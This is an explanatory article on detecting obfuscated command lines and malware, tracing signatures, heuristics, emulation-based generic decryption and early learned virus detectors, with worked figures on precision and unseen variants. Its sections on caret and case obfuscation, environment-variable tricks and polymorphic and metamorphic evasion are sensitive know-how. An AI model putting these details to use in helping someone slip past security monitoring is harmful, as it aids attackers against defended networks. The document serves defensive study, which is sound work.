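# Signatures and learned classifiers for detecting obfuscated commands: what antivirus history predicts about language models and unseen variants

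## Signatures, classifiers and obfuscated commands

Command obfuscation means rewriting a computer command so that its text changes but its effect stays the same. Attackers use it to get past security software that searches for the text of known attacks. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists techniques including extra spaces and escape characters, unusual capitals, split strings and standard encodings such as Base64. The problem is older than command-line attacks. In the 1990s virus writers released polymorphic viruses, whose code looked different in every infected file, so antivirus companies had to detect copies that nobody had seen before. Defenders have since tried hand-written patterns, scoring rules, statistical classifiers and, most recently, language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of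 text. With all of these methods, the makers of a detector have a finite set of examples, and an attacker can write something that is not among them.

### Command lines and living off the land

A command line is a line of text that tells an operating system's shell, the program that carries out such lines, what to run. Windows has two shells, the older Command shell (cmd) and PowerShell, according to Microsoft's *Windows Commands*. On Linux the usual shell is bash. A command line names a program and often adds arguments, such as a file to open or an option to switch on. People type some command lines, but software writes far more, because programs constantly start other programs. Microsoft's *Everyone quotes command line arguments the wrong way*, a post for software developers, explains that each Windows process has a single command-line string.

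Windows can record these strings. Turner's *Command line process auditing* describes event 4688, which Windows adds to its security log when a process starts, and a setting that includes the full command line in that event. With the setting on, an analyst can see which script the script host wscript.exe ran, rather than only that wscript.exe ran. The setting is off by default. Command lines sometimes contain passwords, which anyone with access to the log can read if the setting is on.

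Defenders want a record of command lines because attackers can use programs already installed on the machine, a technique called living off the land. CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries, explains that security products trust these programs because the files are genuine and administrators use them every day. Checking the files finds nothing wrong, so the command line becomes the main evidence, and the agencies tell organisations to log it.

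The method is common. Bitdefender (2025), a security company that sells a product for restricting built-in programs, analysed 700,000 security incidents and found such programs in 84% of the severe ones. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) states that 82% of the company's 2025 detections were malware-free, although that figure includes intrusions with stolen passwords. Blocking the tools is rarely practical. Bitdefender saw PowerShell activity on 73% of the computers it monitored, many more than administrators alone could account for, because ordinary third-party applications run PowerShell code without showing a window.

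### Three ways to reach a decision

A signature is a fixed pattern that identifies a known threat, such as a byte string or a regular expression (a compact notation for a set of strings). The detector compares every command with every pattern and raises an alert on a match. Analysts can read a signature, see why it matched and correct it. However, a signature can only detect text that someone has described beforehand. *You Cannot Escape Me* (2023) examined the Sigma repository, a widely used public collection of signatures for Windows process events, and warned that evasions can leave critical blind spots in a company's monitoring.

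A heuristic is a hand-written rule or score that flags suspicious features without identifying a known threat. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Command Obfuscation* (2025) gives a typical example, which counts escape characters and symbols and measures the command's entropy. Entropy is how unpredictable the sequence of characters is, and it tends to be high in encoded text. Each organisation sets its own thresholds. A rule like this can catch a command that nobody has seen before, but only if the command is odd in a way the rule's author anticipated.

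A learned classifier gets its decision rule from labelled examples. Developers collect commands, label each one as, say, malicious or harmless, and convert the text into numbers, for instance by recording which words or fragments occur in it. A fitting procedure then adjusts the classifier's internal weights so that its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The classifier scores each new command, and the detector raises an alert if the score passes a chosen threshold. The range and frequency of the examples make up the training distribution. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) describes examples generated by a language model, which produced both malicious and ordinary uses of the same Windows programs, and a checking step that confirmed each label. Learned classifiers are attractive because nobody has to write down what they should look for, but this also makes it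 hard to predict which new commands they will catch.

The approaches mix in practice. *You Cannot Escape Me* proposed a system that compares each event with existing rules and with harmless events from the organisation's history, to find commands that resemble a rule's target without matching the rule.

### How many ways there are to write "whoami"

The harmless Windows command whoami displays the current domain and user name, according to Microsoft's *whoami*. Windows accepts each of its six letters in either case, so the word has 2^6 = 64 spellings. The Command shell, cmd, also uses the caret (^) as an escape character. Outside quotation marks, cmd drops the caret and copies the next character unchanged, so a caret between two ordinary letters has no effect. Each of the five gaps between letters can be empty or hold one caret, which gives 2^5 = 32 patterns. Any spelling can go with any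 pattern, so 64 × 32 = 2,048 different texts run the same program. A command of n letters has 2^(2n−1) such texts, or about 550 billion for twenty letters.

A signature consisting of the literal word whoami matches only one of the 2,048 variants. Listing the others is feasible for such a short word but impractical for most real commands, which is why Outrata, Polak and Kopp (2024), in *Command-line Obfuscation Detection using Small Language Models*, turned from signatures to a learned model at Cisco. A single signature can still match all 2,048 variants if the text is first converted to lower case and the carets are deleted. This is an example of normalisation, which undoes the rewriting before matching, whether by rule, by emulation (running a program inside a simulated computer) or by actual execution. A regular expression that allows either case and an optional caret between letters also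 matches every variant.

Normalisation has to follow the shell's own behaviour closely. For example, cmd keeps carets inside quotation marks, so a normaliser that deletes every caret will turn some commands into different ones. Whether carets appear in a log entry also depends on which process the entry records. cmd removes the carets before it starts whoami, so the entry for the whoami process lacks them, but the entry for a cmd process that received the whole line as its argument still has them.

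The larger limit is that each normalisation step undoes only one kind of rewriting. The Command shell also replaces the names of environment variables, which are stored pieces of text, with their values. If a command assembles the word whoami from such variables, the logged text may not contain it in any spelling, so lower-casing and removing carets will not recover it. The signature fails until someone adds a step that looks up the variables. CISA reports that state-sponsored groups have put environment variables into command arguments and have also used alternative syntax that the target program accepts.

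### Obfuscated is not the same as malicious

Detecting obfuscated commands and detecting malicious ones are separate tasks, and a detector can be good at one and poor at the other. Many malicious commands are in plain text. For example, *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* includes an unobfuscated malicious command in which the Windows file manager opens a shortcut, named like an invoice, from a public folder.

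Harmless software also produces some very odd commands. Microsoft's post advises developers whose command lines will pass through cmd to put a caret before every special character, "or each character". A programmer who follows that advice literally will put carets throughout ordinary commands.

Outrata and colleagues trained a model to detect obfuscation, ran it on 24 million commands from three days of customer logs, and sorted its 769 alerts by hand. Of these, 38 were obfuscated and malicious or probably malicious, 148 were obfuscated and harmless, and 583 were not obfuscated. The model was therefore right in 24% of its alerts if every obfuscated command counts as a correct alert, but in only 5% if the command must also be malicious or probably malicious.

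The tasks also need different normalisation. Lower-casing a command helps a detector find a known attack under the obfuscation, but it removes the strange capitals that another detector looks for.

Classifying commands as malicious has a further limit, because the same command can be innocent or malicious depending on who runs it. An administrator and an intruder may both type `whoami`, and no classifier given only that text can distinguish them. CISA recommends that organisations record which accounts normally use which tools, on which machines and at what hours, and compare new activity with that record.

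### Three grades of unseen variant

"Unseen" can mean very different things. Suppose developers train a detector on some mixed-case spellings of whoami and, separately, on some copies with carets.

A **new instance** is an unseen variant made by a transformation that already appears in the detector's training examples, such as a command capitalized in a new pattern.

A **new combination** mixes transformations that the detector has encountered only separately, in this example capitals and carets in one command. Combinations quickly outnumber the other variants. Of the 2,048 texts, 1,953 have both kinds of change, and the other 95 have one kind or none.

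A **new transformation** is a kind of rewriting that is not in the detector's rules or training data. An example for this detector would be building the word from environment variables.

The grade depends on the detector as much as on the command. Environment variables are not new to a classifier that was trained on examples of them. For a language model trained on a large part of the public web, it may be impossible to say with confidence which kinds of rewriting appeared in the training text, so a test that seems to use a new transformation may be a new instance of one the model has already seen.

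Published tests do not always fit into one grade. In *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells*, Trizna, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) studied commands that make a compromised Linux machine open a connection to an attacker, who can then control it. They wrote command templates with blanks for details such as the address, port and file name, filled the blanks in many ways, and used 70% of the templates for training and 30% for testing. The full structure of a test command is therefore absent from the training data, but many templates share parts, so the test covers new instances and new combinations better than new transformations.

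The reason a variant is new also matters. Drift is change in threats over time that is not aimed at a particular detector, as when attackers adopt other tools or update a malware family. Harmless commands change too, so Trizna and colleagues collected their harmless test commands a month after the training ones. Deliberate evasion is change an adversary makes to escape a particular detector. Trizna and colleagues tested it in separate experiments.

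Under drift, a detector's average performance on last month's threats is a reasonable first guess at its performance on next month's. That guess is unreliable under deliberate evasion, because the attacker chooses the variant. A detector that catches 99% of the 2,048 spellings misses about twenty, and an attacker who can test spellings against it needs to find only one of those.

### What rarity does to an alert

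Three measures describe how well a detector works. Recall, or detection rate, is the share of malicious or obfuscated items that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (for an obfuscation detector, the items that are not obfuscated). Precision is the share of flagged items that really are what the detector looks for. Recall and the false-positive rate each concern one class of command. Precision depends on both, and on how common the target is. If p is the target's share of all commands, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

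precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

Outrata and colleagues estimate that their customers' logs contain roughly one target per 300,000 commands. A detector with 99% recall would find nearly every target, but its precision would depend on how many false alarms it raised among the other commands.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per 300,000 commands | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 3% |
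| 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 77% |

Raising recall from 99% to 100% would hardly change the right-hand column, but a tenfold cut in false alarms changes it a great deal. Developers often make that cut by raising the threshold, which lowers recall. The company network that Trizna and colleagues studied had about 50,000 Linux machines and produced some 12 million events a day. A false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would give the people who read the alerts about 1,200 false alarms a day, which Trizna and colleagues regard as impractical. They set their main comparison at 1 in 100,000, or about 120 a day.

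A laboratory test with equal numbers of harmless and malicious commands doesn't show any of this, because even a false-positive rate of 1% leaves precision near 99%. In live logs, analysts can calculate precision by checking the alerts, but recall usually remains unknown because nobody reads the other 24 million commands.

### What the variants share

The shell runs all 2,048 spellings of whoami as the same command. A normaliser captures this equivalence because a person wrote the shell's rules into it. It is an open question whether a learned model recognises what the variants share or only the variants it was trained on.

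Training data has a large influence on detection. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the classifier that Trizna and colleagues trained on many generated variants of each template detected 99.94% of the test attacks. The same type of classifier, trained on one default version of each template, detected 7.12%. Repeating the default versions until they were as numerous as the harmless commands raised this only to 7.75%, so the gain came from variety, not quantity. The model's design may also matter. *SENTINEL* (2026), a detector for Windows command lines that processes text partly character by character, scored 8.0 percentage points above baselines that relied on varied training examples alone. Its developers credit the architecture for the difference.

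High detection of new instances does not show whether a model's weights in effect cancel out carets or the model only recognizes the look of words full of carets. Testing on new combinations of transformations begins to distinguish the two. Recognizing a familiar look does not help with a new transformation, unless the result happens to look strange in a way that also occurred in the training data.

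## Polymorphic viruses and detection by emulation, 1990–1997

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Fred Cohen, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on viruses in the 1980s, included altered copies in his definition with the phrase "possibly evolved" (quoted in Pearce's *Viral Polymorphism*, 2003). Early viruses copied themselves byte for byte, and plain signatures caught them. By 1991 polymorphic viruses were spreading, and plain signatures could not catch them because their code changed from copy to copy. Several companies adopted the same remedy in the mid-1990s. They ran the suspect program in a simulated computer until it had decrypted itself, then searched for a signature as before.

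### Searching files for strings

Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, describes how early scanners worked. A researcher who received a new virus looked for a sequence of machine instructions that was unique to the virus and present in every copy. That sequence became the signature. The scanner read all of each program on the disk and reported an infection if it found any signature on its list.

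Scanning entire files was reliable but slow, because the scanner had to look for hundreds of signatures in hundreds of kilobytes of code, sometimes on a 4.77-megahertz machine. Researchers then noticed that most viruses attached themselves to the beginning or end of a program and that almost all were smaller than 4 kilobytes. A scanner could therefore find the vast majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each file.

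Entry-point scanning narrowed the search further. A program's entry point is where execution begins, and almost every virus took it over to run first. The scanner started there, followed any jumps until it reached an instruction that wasn't a jump, and compared the bytes at that location with its signatures.

These shortcuts relied on habits that virus writers could change. In *A Brief History of PC Viruses*, Solomon, who headed one of the early antivirus businesses, gives the example of Commander Bomber, a 1992 virus whose position in the file was unpredictable. A scanner had to go back to reading the whole file or find a cleverer way to locate the virus.

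### Encrypted viruses and short signatures

An encrypted virus stores its body, the part that does the infecting, in scrambled form and carries a short decryption routine that unscrambles it when the program runs. Most such viruses use a new key for each infection, so the stored body changes from file to file. In Nachenberg's example, shifting each letter of VIRUS one place along the alphabet gives WJSVT and shifting each letter two places gives XKTWU, so a scanner looking for VIRUS would miss both.

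But the decryption routine had to stay unencrypted for the computer to run it, and in these viruses it was the same in every copy, so researchers took their signatures from the routine instead. Most routines had at least 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, which was usually enough. Nachenberg notes, however, that shorter signatures made a scanner more likely to report a clean program as infected or to identify the wrong virus, which matters when repairing an infected file.

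If a program's bytes were random, a given two-byte string would occur at any one position with probability 1 in 65,536 (256²), so a scanner that checks 8 kilobytes per file would find it in about 12% of clean files. A ten-byte string would practically never match by accident. Real programs are much less random. Programmers often solve a problem in the same way, and some harmless programs decrypt themselves too. In the June 1992 issue of the British trade journal Virus Bulletin (1992), the antivirus developer Jim Bates described a commercial package whose decryption code exactly matched a known virus's. Other scanners raised false alarms on it.

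Antivirus companies responded with a second check, which Nachenberg calls x-raying. When the scanner found a doubtful signature, it tried to decrypt the bytes that followed, assuming the virus used one of several simple encryption schemes. Finding a known virus body confirmed the infection. X-raying was a form of normalisation, and it often succeeded because a high proportion of encrypted viruses used schemes that were easy to undo.

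### A new decryption routine for every infection

A polymorphic virus combines encryption with a mutation engine, which writes a new decryption routine each time the virus infects a file. The routines all do the same job with different instructions. Because the encryption hides the virus's body and the routine keeps changing, a scanner has no fixed string to search for. According to Nachenberg, the more complex engines could produce "billions of billions of billions" of different routines.

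Mark Washburn wrote the first polymorphic viruses, beginning with 1260, also called V2P1. Solomon reports that the longest string common to all copies of a virus was two bytes in the first few and one byte in the later V2P6. By the calculation above, a two-byte signature would flag about one clean file in eight, and a one-byte signature would flag nearly all of them.

Defenders therefore wrote a separate detection program for each virus or engine. *The Shape Shifters* (1993), a tutorial in Virus Bulletin, explains why this was manageable for the 1260 virus. Every copy used the same eight decryption instructions, in varying order and mixed with instructions that had no effect. No fixed string matched every copy, but a simple program could detect them all by searching for those eight instructions.

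Writing a detector for a more complex engine took days or months, according to Nachenberg. A trained researcher had to take the virus apart, work out what its engine could produce, and write and test code that recognised the results. The finished detector often slowed the scanner and was prone to false alarms, because a good engine's output could be hard to distinguish from legitimate code. Many companies were also poorly equipped to do this work. Solomon says that by 1990 they were relying on search strings that other people had extracted, and polymorphic viruses had no such strings.

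Users could wait months for a scanner that reliably detected Tequila, a Swiss virus. Kaspersky Lab's *Changing threats, changing solutions* identifies it as the first polymorphic virus to circulate outside laboratories, in April 1991. Solomon writes that a few scanners could detect it by May, but that the major scanners did not all detect it reliably until September.

### Scanner tests in 1992

For its June 1992 issue, Virus Bulletin tested 17 scanners on 150 files infected with six polymorphic viruses. Eight scanners found all 150, two found none, and the other seven found between 20 and 149.

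| Virus | Infected files | Scanners that found all | Scanners that found some | Scanners that found none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2P1 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| 1226 | 20 | 13 | 0 | 4 |
| Evil | 20 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| Phoenix | 20 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| Proud | 20 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| V2P6 | 50 | 10 | 3 | 4 |

For five of the six viruses, every scanner found either every copy or none, as one would expect if detection depended on whether the company had already written a detector for that virus. A working detector could handle further copies of the same virus, which were only new instances, but a scanner missed every copy of a virus its company had not yet analysed, which was a new transformation. A good score on familiar viruses therefore predicted little about polymorphic ones. IBM's scanner found all 116 infections in a separate set of viruses then in circulation, but only 20 of the 150 polymorphic infections,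 and those 20 were all V2P1.

The June test left out the Mutation Engine, or MtE, which a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger had released in January. MtE was a module that other virus writers could attach to their own viruses, so one engine could disguise many different viruses. Solomon says the better companies usually shipped a detector quickly that found between 90% and 99% of copies, and later one that found 100%.

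It was difficult to show that a scanner detected every form of a polymorphic virus. Virus Bulletin (September 1992) described two attempts. Vesselin Bontchev at the University of Hamburg generated 20,000 samples to test scanners whose makers guaranteed detection. Fridrik Skulason, the journal's technical editor, generated slightly more than a million overnight and ran his own scanner, F-PROT, on them, and it missed none. The journal added that this did not prove F-PROT would detect every form, only that a miss was very unlikely.

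By a standard statistical rule, if a detector misses none of n random samples, one can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/n. That limit is 1 in 6,700 for the Hamburg test and 1 in 330,000 for Skulason's million-sample test. If the four billion forms Dark Avenger had advertised were all equally common, a scanner could pass Skulason's test and still miss some 12,000 of them.

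Researchers disagreed about whether it mattered if a scanner missed 1% of infected files. Solomon argued that the missed files were enough to start the next outbreak, and that they would accumulate with each cleaning until the scanner reported nothing because it could not detect any of the remaining infections. Others, according to Virus Bulletin, thought 99% was adequate, since detecting a few infected files was enough for the owner to know to erase every program and restore clean copies. Both arguments can be right. If a scanner has an independent 99% chance of detecting each infected file, it will almost certainly detect at least one out of ten, but it will miss about ten out of a thousand.

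Detectors for MtE worked on any virus that used it. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (1992) reported that Joe Wells, a researcher at the antivirus company Certus, had detected such viruses by looking for the engine rather than the individual virus. Solomon thinks this is why virus writers largely lost interest in MtE, and he counts only one or two dozen viruses that used it.

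Detectors written for MtE did not work on other polymorphic engines. Solomon describes the Trident Polymorphic Engine, which appeared in 1993, as much harder to detect reliably than MtE, with attempts to detect it very prone to false alarms. In *Comparative Review*, a later test of scanners, the network product InocuLAN detected MtE but very few of the newer and more complex polymorphic viruses. It scored 97.4% on the standard set of viruses and 12.6% on the polymorphic set. IBM AntiVirus scored 99.6% and 55.1% on the same two sets.

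### Generic decryption

By 1997 several companies had adopted what Nachenberg, who worked at the antivirus company Symantec, calls generic decryption. This method does not need a separate detector for each engine. It works because a polymorphic virus has to decrypt its body before it can infect anything, and the decrypted body is the same in every copy.

A generic decryption scanner has three components. The emulator runs the suspect program in a simulated computer, so it cannot affect the real one. The signature scanner searches the simulated memory for known viruses. The control module sets how long the program runs and when the scanner searches.

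The scanner loads the suspect program into the emulator and starts it at its entry point. If a polymorphic virus has infected the program, the decryption routine soon runs and writes the decrypted virus body into the simulated memory. At regular intervals, the control module pauses the emulation and calls the signature scanner, which searches the regions of memory that the program has changed. If a signature matches, the scanner reports the virus by name. Otherwise, the emulation continues until the control module stops it.

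In the letter-shift example, the file contains XKTWU and a routine that moves each letter back two places. The emulator runs the routine, VIRUS appears in memory, and the old signature matches. The result in memory is the same whether the routine moves the letters back by two at once, moves them back by one twice, or performs a hundred pointless steps in between.

The method also reduced false alarms, because researchers could again take long signatures from the virus body instead of short ones from the decryption routine. It cut the time to add detection for a new polymorphic virus from days or months to minutes or hours. Nachenberg calls it the most cost-effective method so far for the widest variety of polymorphic viruses, although he gives no detection rates and his employer sold antivirus software. According to Kaspersky Lab's history, polymorphic viruses made emulation essential, along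 with cryptanalysis and statistical analysis.

Generic decryption ends with the same kind of string search that polymorphic viruses had defeated. The search can work again because the emulator first runs the virus, which decrypts itself. The emulator contains no description of any mutation engine, only the rules of the processor, which a virus must follow to run. A new engine therefore usually required no change to the emulator, whereas a hand-written detector had to account for a new transformation. Defenders later applied the same principle to scripts, using interfaces that pass decoded code to a scanner.

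Generic decryption by itself detected a virus only if someone had already taken a signature from its body. With an unknown virus, the emulator would decrypt the body, but the search would find no match. Recognising such a virus required another method, such as heuristic scoring of what the program did in the emulator.

### When to stop emulating

Nachenberg considers the control module perhaps the hardest part to design. The scanner can stop emulating an infected file when a signature matches, but a clean program never produces a match, so the scanner has to give up on it at some point. Most users have no infected files, so the scanner spends most of its time on clean programs.

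Nachenberg estimated that emulating each program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses. At that rate, scanning a disk with a thousand programs would take three and a half days. Stopping after 15 instructions would be fast, but some viruses began their decryption routines with instructions that did nothing, so the scanner might stop before decryption started. A control module could allow more time for programs that seemed to be decrypting something. But this method again depends on recognizing decryption, and a virus that evades recognition may still be encrypted when the time runs out. In 1997 antivirus researchers had not agreed on a good design, and each product had its own.

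The emulator also had to behave exactly like the computer on which the virus would run. Nachenberg gave the example of a virus whose decryption routine used instructions specific to the Intel 80286 processor. An emulator of the later 80486 might fail to decrypt it, although the virus would still work on older machines. Emulating every file on each of some 20 processor types would make the scanner unusably slow. Companies could write special detectors for such viruses only if there were few of them. Nachenberg warned that whole classes of polymorphic viruses could defeat generic decryption and might be no harder to write than existing ones.

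### Viruses with no constant body

Generic decryption works on polymorphic viruses because they vary the decryption routine but keep the same body. Metamorphic viruses rewrite the body as well, so their copies contain different instructions even while running. An emulator can therefore run a metamorphic virus to the end without exposing a string that all copies share.

Pearce describes two viruses that appeared after Nachenberg's article. Zmist, from 2001, scattered pieces of itself through the program it infected. The entry point could still belong to the original program, with the virus taking control somewhere in the middle, so a scanner that checked only the entry point would find nothing unusual. An emulator might also have to run much of the original program before reaching any of the virus's code. Simile, from 2002, had about 14,000 lines of assembly code, most of them for the engine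 that rewrote the virus.

A signature could work again only if a normaliser converted all the equivalent versions of the body into one standard form. This is harder than decryption, because an encrypted virus supplies the routine that restores its original body. A metamorphic virus does not need to restore an original, so the defender has to define the standard form and find a way to reach it from every version.

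### Cohen's proof

Even a perfect emulator with unlimited time would not make a perfect virus detector. Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. His proof by contradiction resembles Alan Turing's earlier proof that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop.

Suppose a perfect detector D exists. Given any program, D finishes in a finite time and correctly outputs "virus" or "not a virus". Someone could then write a program C that runs a copy of D on itself. If D outputs "virus", C stops without infecting anything. If D outputs "not a virus", C infects another program. D is wrong about C in both cases. The same construction works against any other candidate, so no perfect detector can exist.

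The proof rules out only a detector that produces neither false positives nor false negatives. Avoiding one kind of error is trivial. When Solomon told a conference that nobody could ever write a virus undetectable by a scanner, Virus Bulletin jokingly agreed, because a scanner could mark all files. Such a scanner has perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 100%, while a scanner that never raises an alarm has no false positives but misses every virus.

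A detector can also avoid the contradiction by solving a narrower problem. A computer can always determine whether a program, started in a fixed state, will expose a known signature within its first million instructions, by running those instructions and checking for the signature. Generic decryption solves a problem of this kind. It misses programs that expose a signature later or only under other conditions.

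Solomon was not much impressed by Cohen's theorem, and remarked that nobody had ever thought perfect detection possible. For antivirus companies, the more useful number was the error rate on the viruses and harmless programs that people actually had on their computers, and the theorem sets no bound on that rate. It proves that every detector is wrong about at least one possible program, but that program may never be written.

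## The first learned virus detectors, 1994–2006

Generic decryption still needed a signature for each new virus, and the update could take several months to reach a substantial fraction of customers, according to *Adaptive statistical regression and classification of data strings*, a patent by Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues that IBM filed in May 1994. Experts also wrote heuristics to detect unknown viruses. The inventors thought that, with thousands of viruses, it was too hard for people to choose the features and weigh them well, so they proposed that a program learn to do both from examples.

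IBM and two academic groups built learned virus detectors between 1994 and 2006. Each detector caught more than 90% of the unseen malware in at least one of its developers' tests. But the tests differed in how new the malware was, and none used malware written to escape the detector.

### IBM's network for boot sectors

The boot sector is a block of code, 512 bytes long on a PC, that the computer loads from a disk when it starts. *Neural networks for computer virus recognition* (Tesauro, Kephart and Sorkin, 1996) reports that boot sector viruses were only about 5% of known viruses but caused nearly 90% of incidents. A detector for this class alone could therefore detect most infections. Boot sectors were also short and all the same length, which made viruses easier to detect in them than in programs of any size.

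The difficulty was a shortage of examples. In *The Hot Zone*, a magazine article about the project, Rao mentions a speaker at a 1995 antivirus conference who argued that neural networks could not detect viruses because there were too few samples to train them. A neural network is a learned classifier that passes numbers through weighted connections, and it needs many more examples than it has inputs. IBM had 105 infected boot sectors for training, so the team reduced each boot sector to 51 counts of particular three-byte sequences, or trigrams.

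A program listed every trigram in the infected training sectors and discarded those that occurred in clean boot sectors or were common in ordinary programs. Tens of thousands could remain. It then chose a small set of these that included at least four from every infected training sector, so a modified virus that had lost one would still have at least three.

This selection created a problem with false alarms. No trigram from a clean training sector could be a feature, so every clean example had a count of zero on all 51 inputs. The network could get a perfect training score by flagging any sector that contained even one of the 51 trigrams. In random bytes, one of them would turn up in about one sector in 650, and real code is much more repetitive. The team therefore cut 512-byte pieces out of ordinary programs, labelled them clean and kept 97 for training. Some of these pieces contained a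 few of the trigrams, which trained the network not to flag a sector on that basis alone.

The network multiplied each trigram count by a weight, added the results and converted the total to a number between 0 and 1. It classified an input as infected if that number was above 0.5. The team trained it on 247 examples: the 105 infected sectors, 45 clean ones and the 97 pieces of ordinary programs. The network had only about one weight per trigram, which limited its ability to memorise individual viruses.

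Kephart and colleagues tested IBM's network on 84 boot sectors it had not been trained on. It detected 58 of the 64 infected ones, a recall of 91%, and passed all 20 clean ones. In a later paper on learned detectors, Schultz, Eskin and colleagues credit the network with 80–85% recall on unknown boot viruses and a false-positive rate below 1%. The 20 clean sectors in the patent are too few to establish such a low rate. By the 3/n rule, a detector that passes all 20 may still flag up to about 15% of clean sectors.

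The network could recognise a new virus only if the virus shared fragments with earlier ones. A boot sector with none of the 51 trigrams gave the network the same input as a clean training sector, whatever its code did. The patent allowed a random division into training and test sets, which could put relatives of the same virus in both. The test is therefore best read as measuring detection of new instances, and perhaps of new combinations of known fragments.

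### Half a dozen viruses on millions of desktops

By 1995 IBM had put the network into its commercial antivirus product, according to *Biologically Inspired Defenses Against Computer Viruses* (1995), and the company later distributed it to millions of users. Steve White, a senior manager at IBM, told Rao that the network had found about half a dozen previously unknown boot viruses and raised only three false alarms. All three were on security programs whose code resembled that of viruses.

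The network raised three false alarms across millions of machines, a far better record than could have been predicted from the laboratory test. One likely reason is that it checked only boot sectors, and many PCs had identical ones. Its recall in use is unknown because White gave no figure for the viruses it missed.

Detecting viruses in programs was harder. Arnold and Tesauro (2000), in *Automatically Generated Win32 Heuristic Virus Detection*, applied the same technique to viruses that infect 32-bit Windows programs, and found that each network alone raised too many false alarms for real use. They trained several networks and combined their outputs by voting, which made the risk of false alarms as low as they wished while missing only slightly more viruses. If three networks each flagged 1% of clean files and their errors were independent, all three would flag only one clean file in a million.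 But networks trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

Meanwhile, the threat moved away from boot sectors. In the reports Virus Bulletin published in October 2000, boot viruses made up 0.5% of the total, scripts 71.4%, and macro viruses, which spread in office documents, 22.4%. IBM's network could have been as accurate as ever on boot sectors and still have missed almost everything in circulation. A test on held-out boot viruses could not have predicted the effect of this drift.

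### Rules, strings and bytes in 2001

*Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables* (Schultz, Eskin and colleagues, 2001) extended learned detection to Windows and MS-DOS programs in general. Its dataset contained 3,265 malicious programs from public file servers, 95% viruses and the rest Trojans, and 1,001 clean programs, most from a freshly installed Windows 98 computer with Microsoft Office. A commercial scanner labeled the programs.

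They divided the collection into five equal parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. This procedure, called cross-validation, keeps the test programs out of the training data, but they may still be older than the training programs or belong to the same families.

The researchers compared three learners. RIPPER, which produces short if-then rules, used lists of the library functions that Windows programs request from the operating system. These lists were available for only 244 of the programs, 38 of them malicious. Naive Bayes used the readable text strings inside each program. Multi-Naive Bayes used short byte sequences. It consisted of six Naive Bayes classifiers because the table for a single one did not fit in a gigabyte of memory.

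| Method | Features | Programs | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Byte sequences | 4,266 | 33.75% | 0% |
| RIPPER | Libraries used | 244 | 57.89% | 9.22% |
| RIPPER | Functions called | 244 | 71.05% | 7.77% |
| RIPPER | Number of functions called per library | 244 | 52.63% | 5.34% |
| Naive Bayes | Text strings | 4,266 | 97.43% | 3.80% |
| Multi-Naive Bayes | Byte sequences | 4,266 | 97.76% | 6.01% |

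Naive Bayes treats each string as separate evidence and multiplies the probabilities. In one example from the paper, 45 of 47 occurrences of the string "windows" were in clean programs, while the estimate for "*.COM" was 11 to 1 in favour of malicious. A program with both strings and no others would come out about two to one in favour of clean. But the method also multiplies by each class's share of the collection, which had about three malicious programs for every clean one, so it would classify the program as malicious. On a real computer, clean programs far outnumber malicious ones.

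The researchers could not use a commercial scanner for comparison, because the one that had labelled the collection already had a signature for every malicious program in it, so they built their own signature method. For each malicious program in the training set, the method took the byte sequences that appeared in no clean program and joined them into a single signature. It detected every malicious program in the training set and raised no false alarms.

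The paper's claim that learning more than doubled the detection rate rests on a comparison with the signature method, which had a recall of 33.75% on held-out programs. The comparison leaves out antivirus companies' heuristics because the companies had not published them. A signature made from one program's bytes should rarely match an unrelated program, so the signature method's recall suggests that perhaps a third of the test programs were close relatives of training programs.

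The false-positive rates were too high for a product. The researchers noted that a mail server might need a rate below 1%, but at 0.39% their recall fell to 65.62%. The 0.39% rate is also imprecise, because it represents only about four of the 1,001 clean programs.

They also estimated that, without an update, their method would catch roughly 216 to 270 of the 240 to 300 malicious programs that appeared each month. The estimate assumes that next month's malware resembles a random sample of malware already collected. Kolter and Maloof later tested that assumption more directly.

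### 291 programs found afterwards

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive items. The word VIRUS contains the 3-grams VIR, IRU and RUS, and IBM's trigrams were 3-grams of bytes. For *Learning to detect and classify malicious executables in the wild* (2006), Kolter and Maloof collected 1,971 clean and 1,651 malicious programs, which contained more than 255 million distinct byte n-grams. They used the most relevant n-grams as features and compared several learning methods.

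Boosted decision trees worked best. A decision tree applies a series of tests, in this case for which n-grams a program contains, and each result leads to another test or to a classification. Boosting trains one tree after another, giving more weight to the examples that earlier trees got wrong, and combines their classifications in a weighted vote. The boosted trees had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.996, meaning that a randomly chosen malicious program would score higher than a randomly chosen clean one 99.6% of the time. The methods did less well at identifying what a malicious program did, such as opening a back door or sending mass emails, with an AUC of around 0.9.

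Kolter and Maloof then applied their detectors to 291 malicious programs discovered after they gathered the original collection. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.05, boosted trees detected 98% of these programs. Kolter and Maloof concluded that the method could be the basis of an operational system for detecting undiscovered malware.

This is better evidence than cross-validation because, as in real use, the detector was built before the malware turned up. However, the 291 programs could include new versions of known families as well as unfamiliar malware, and a single recall figure does not separate them. The test measured performance under natural drift over one interval.

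The false-positive rate is the main obstacle to using such a detector. On a computer with 100,000 clean files, a rate of 0.05 means 5,000 false alarms. If the computer also had one malicious file, the detector would probably flag it, but only about one alert in 5,000 would be correct. The 291 test programs were all malicious, so the test could not measure false alarms on new clean software.

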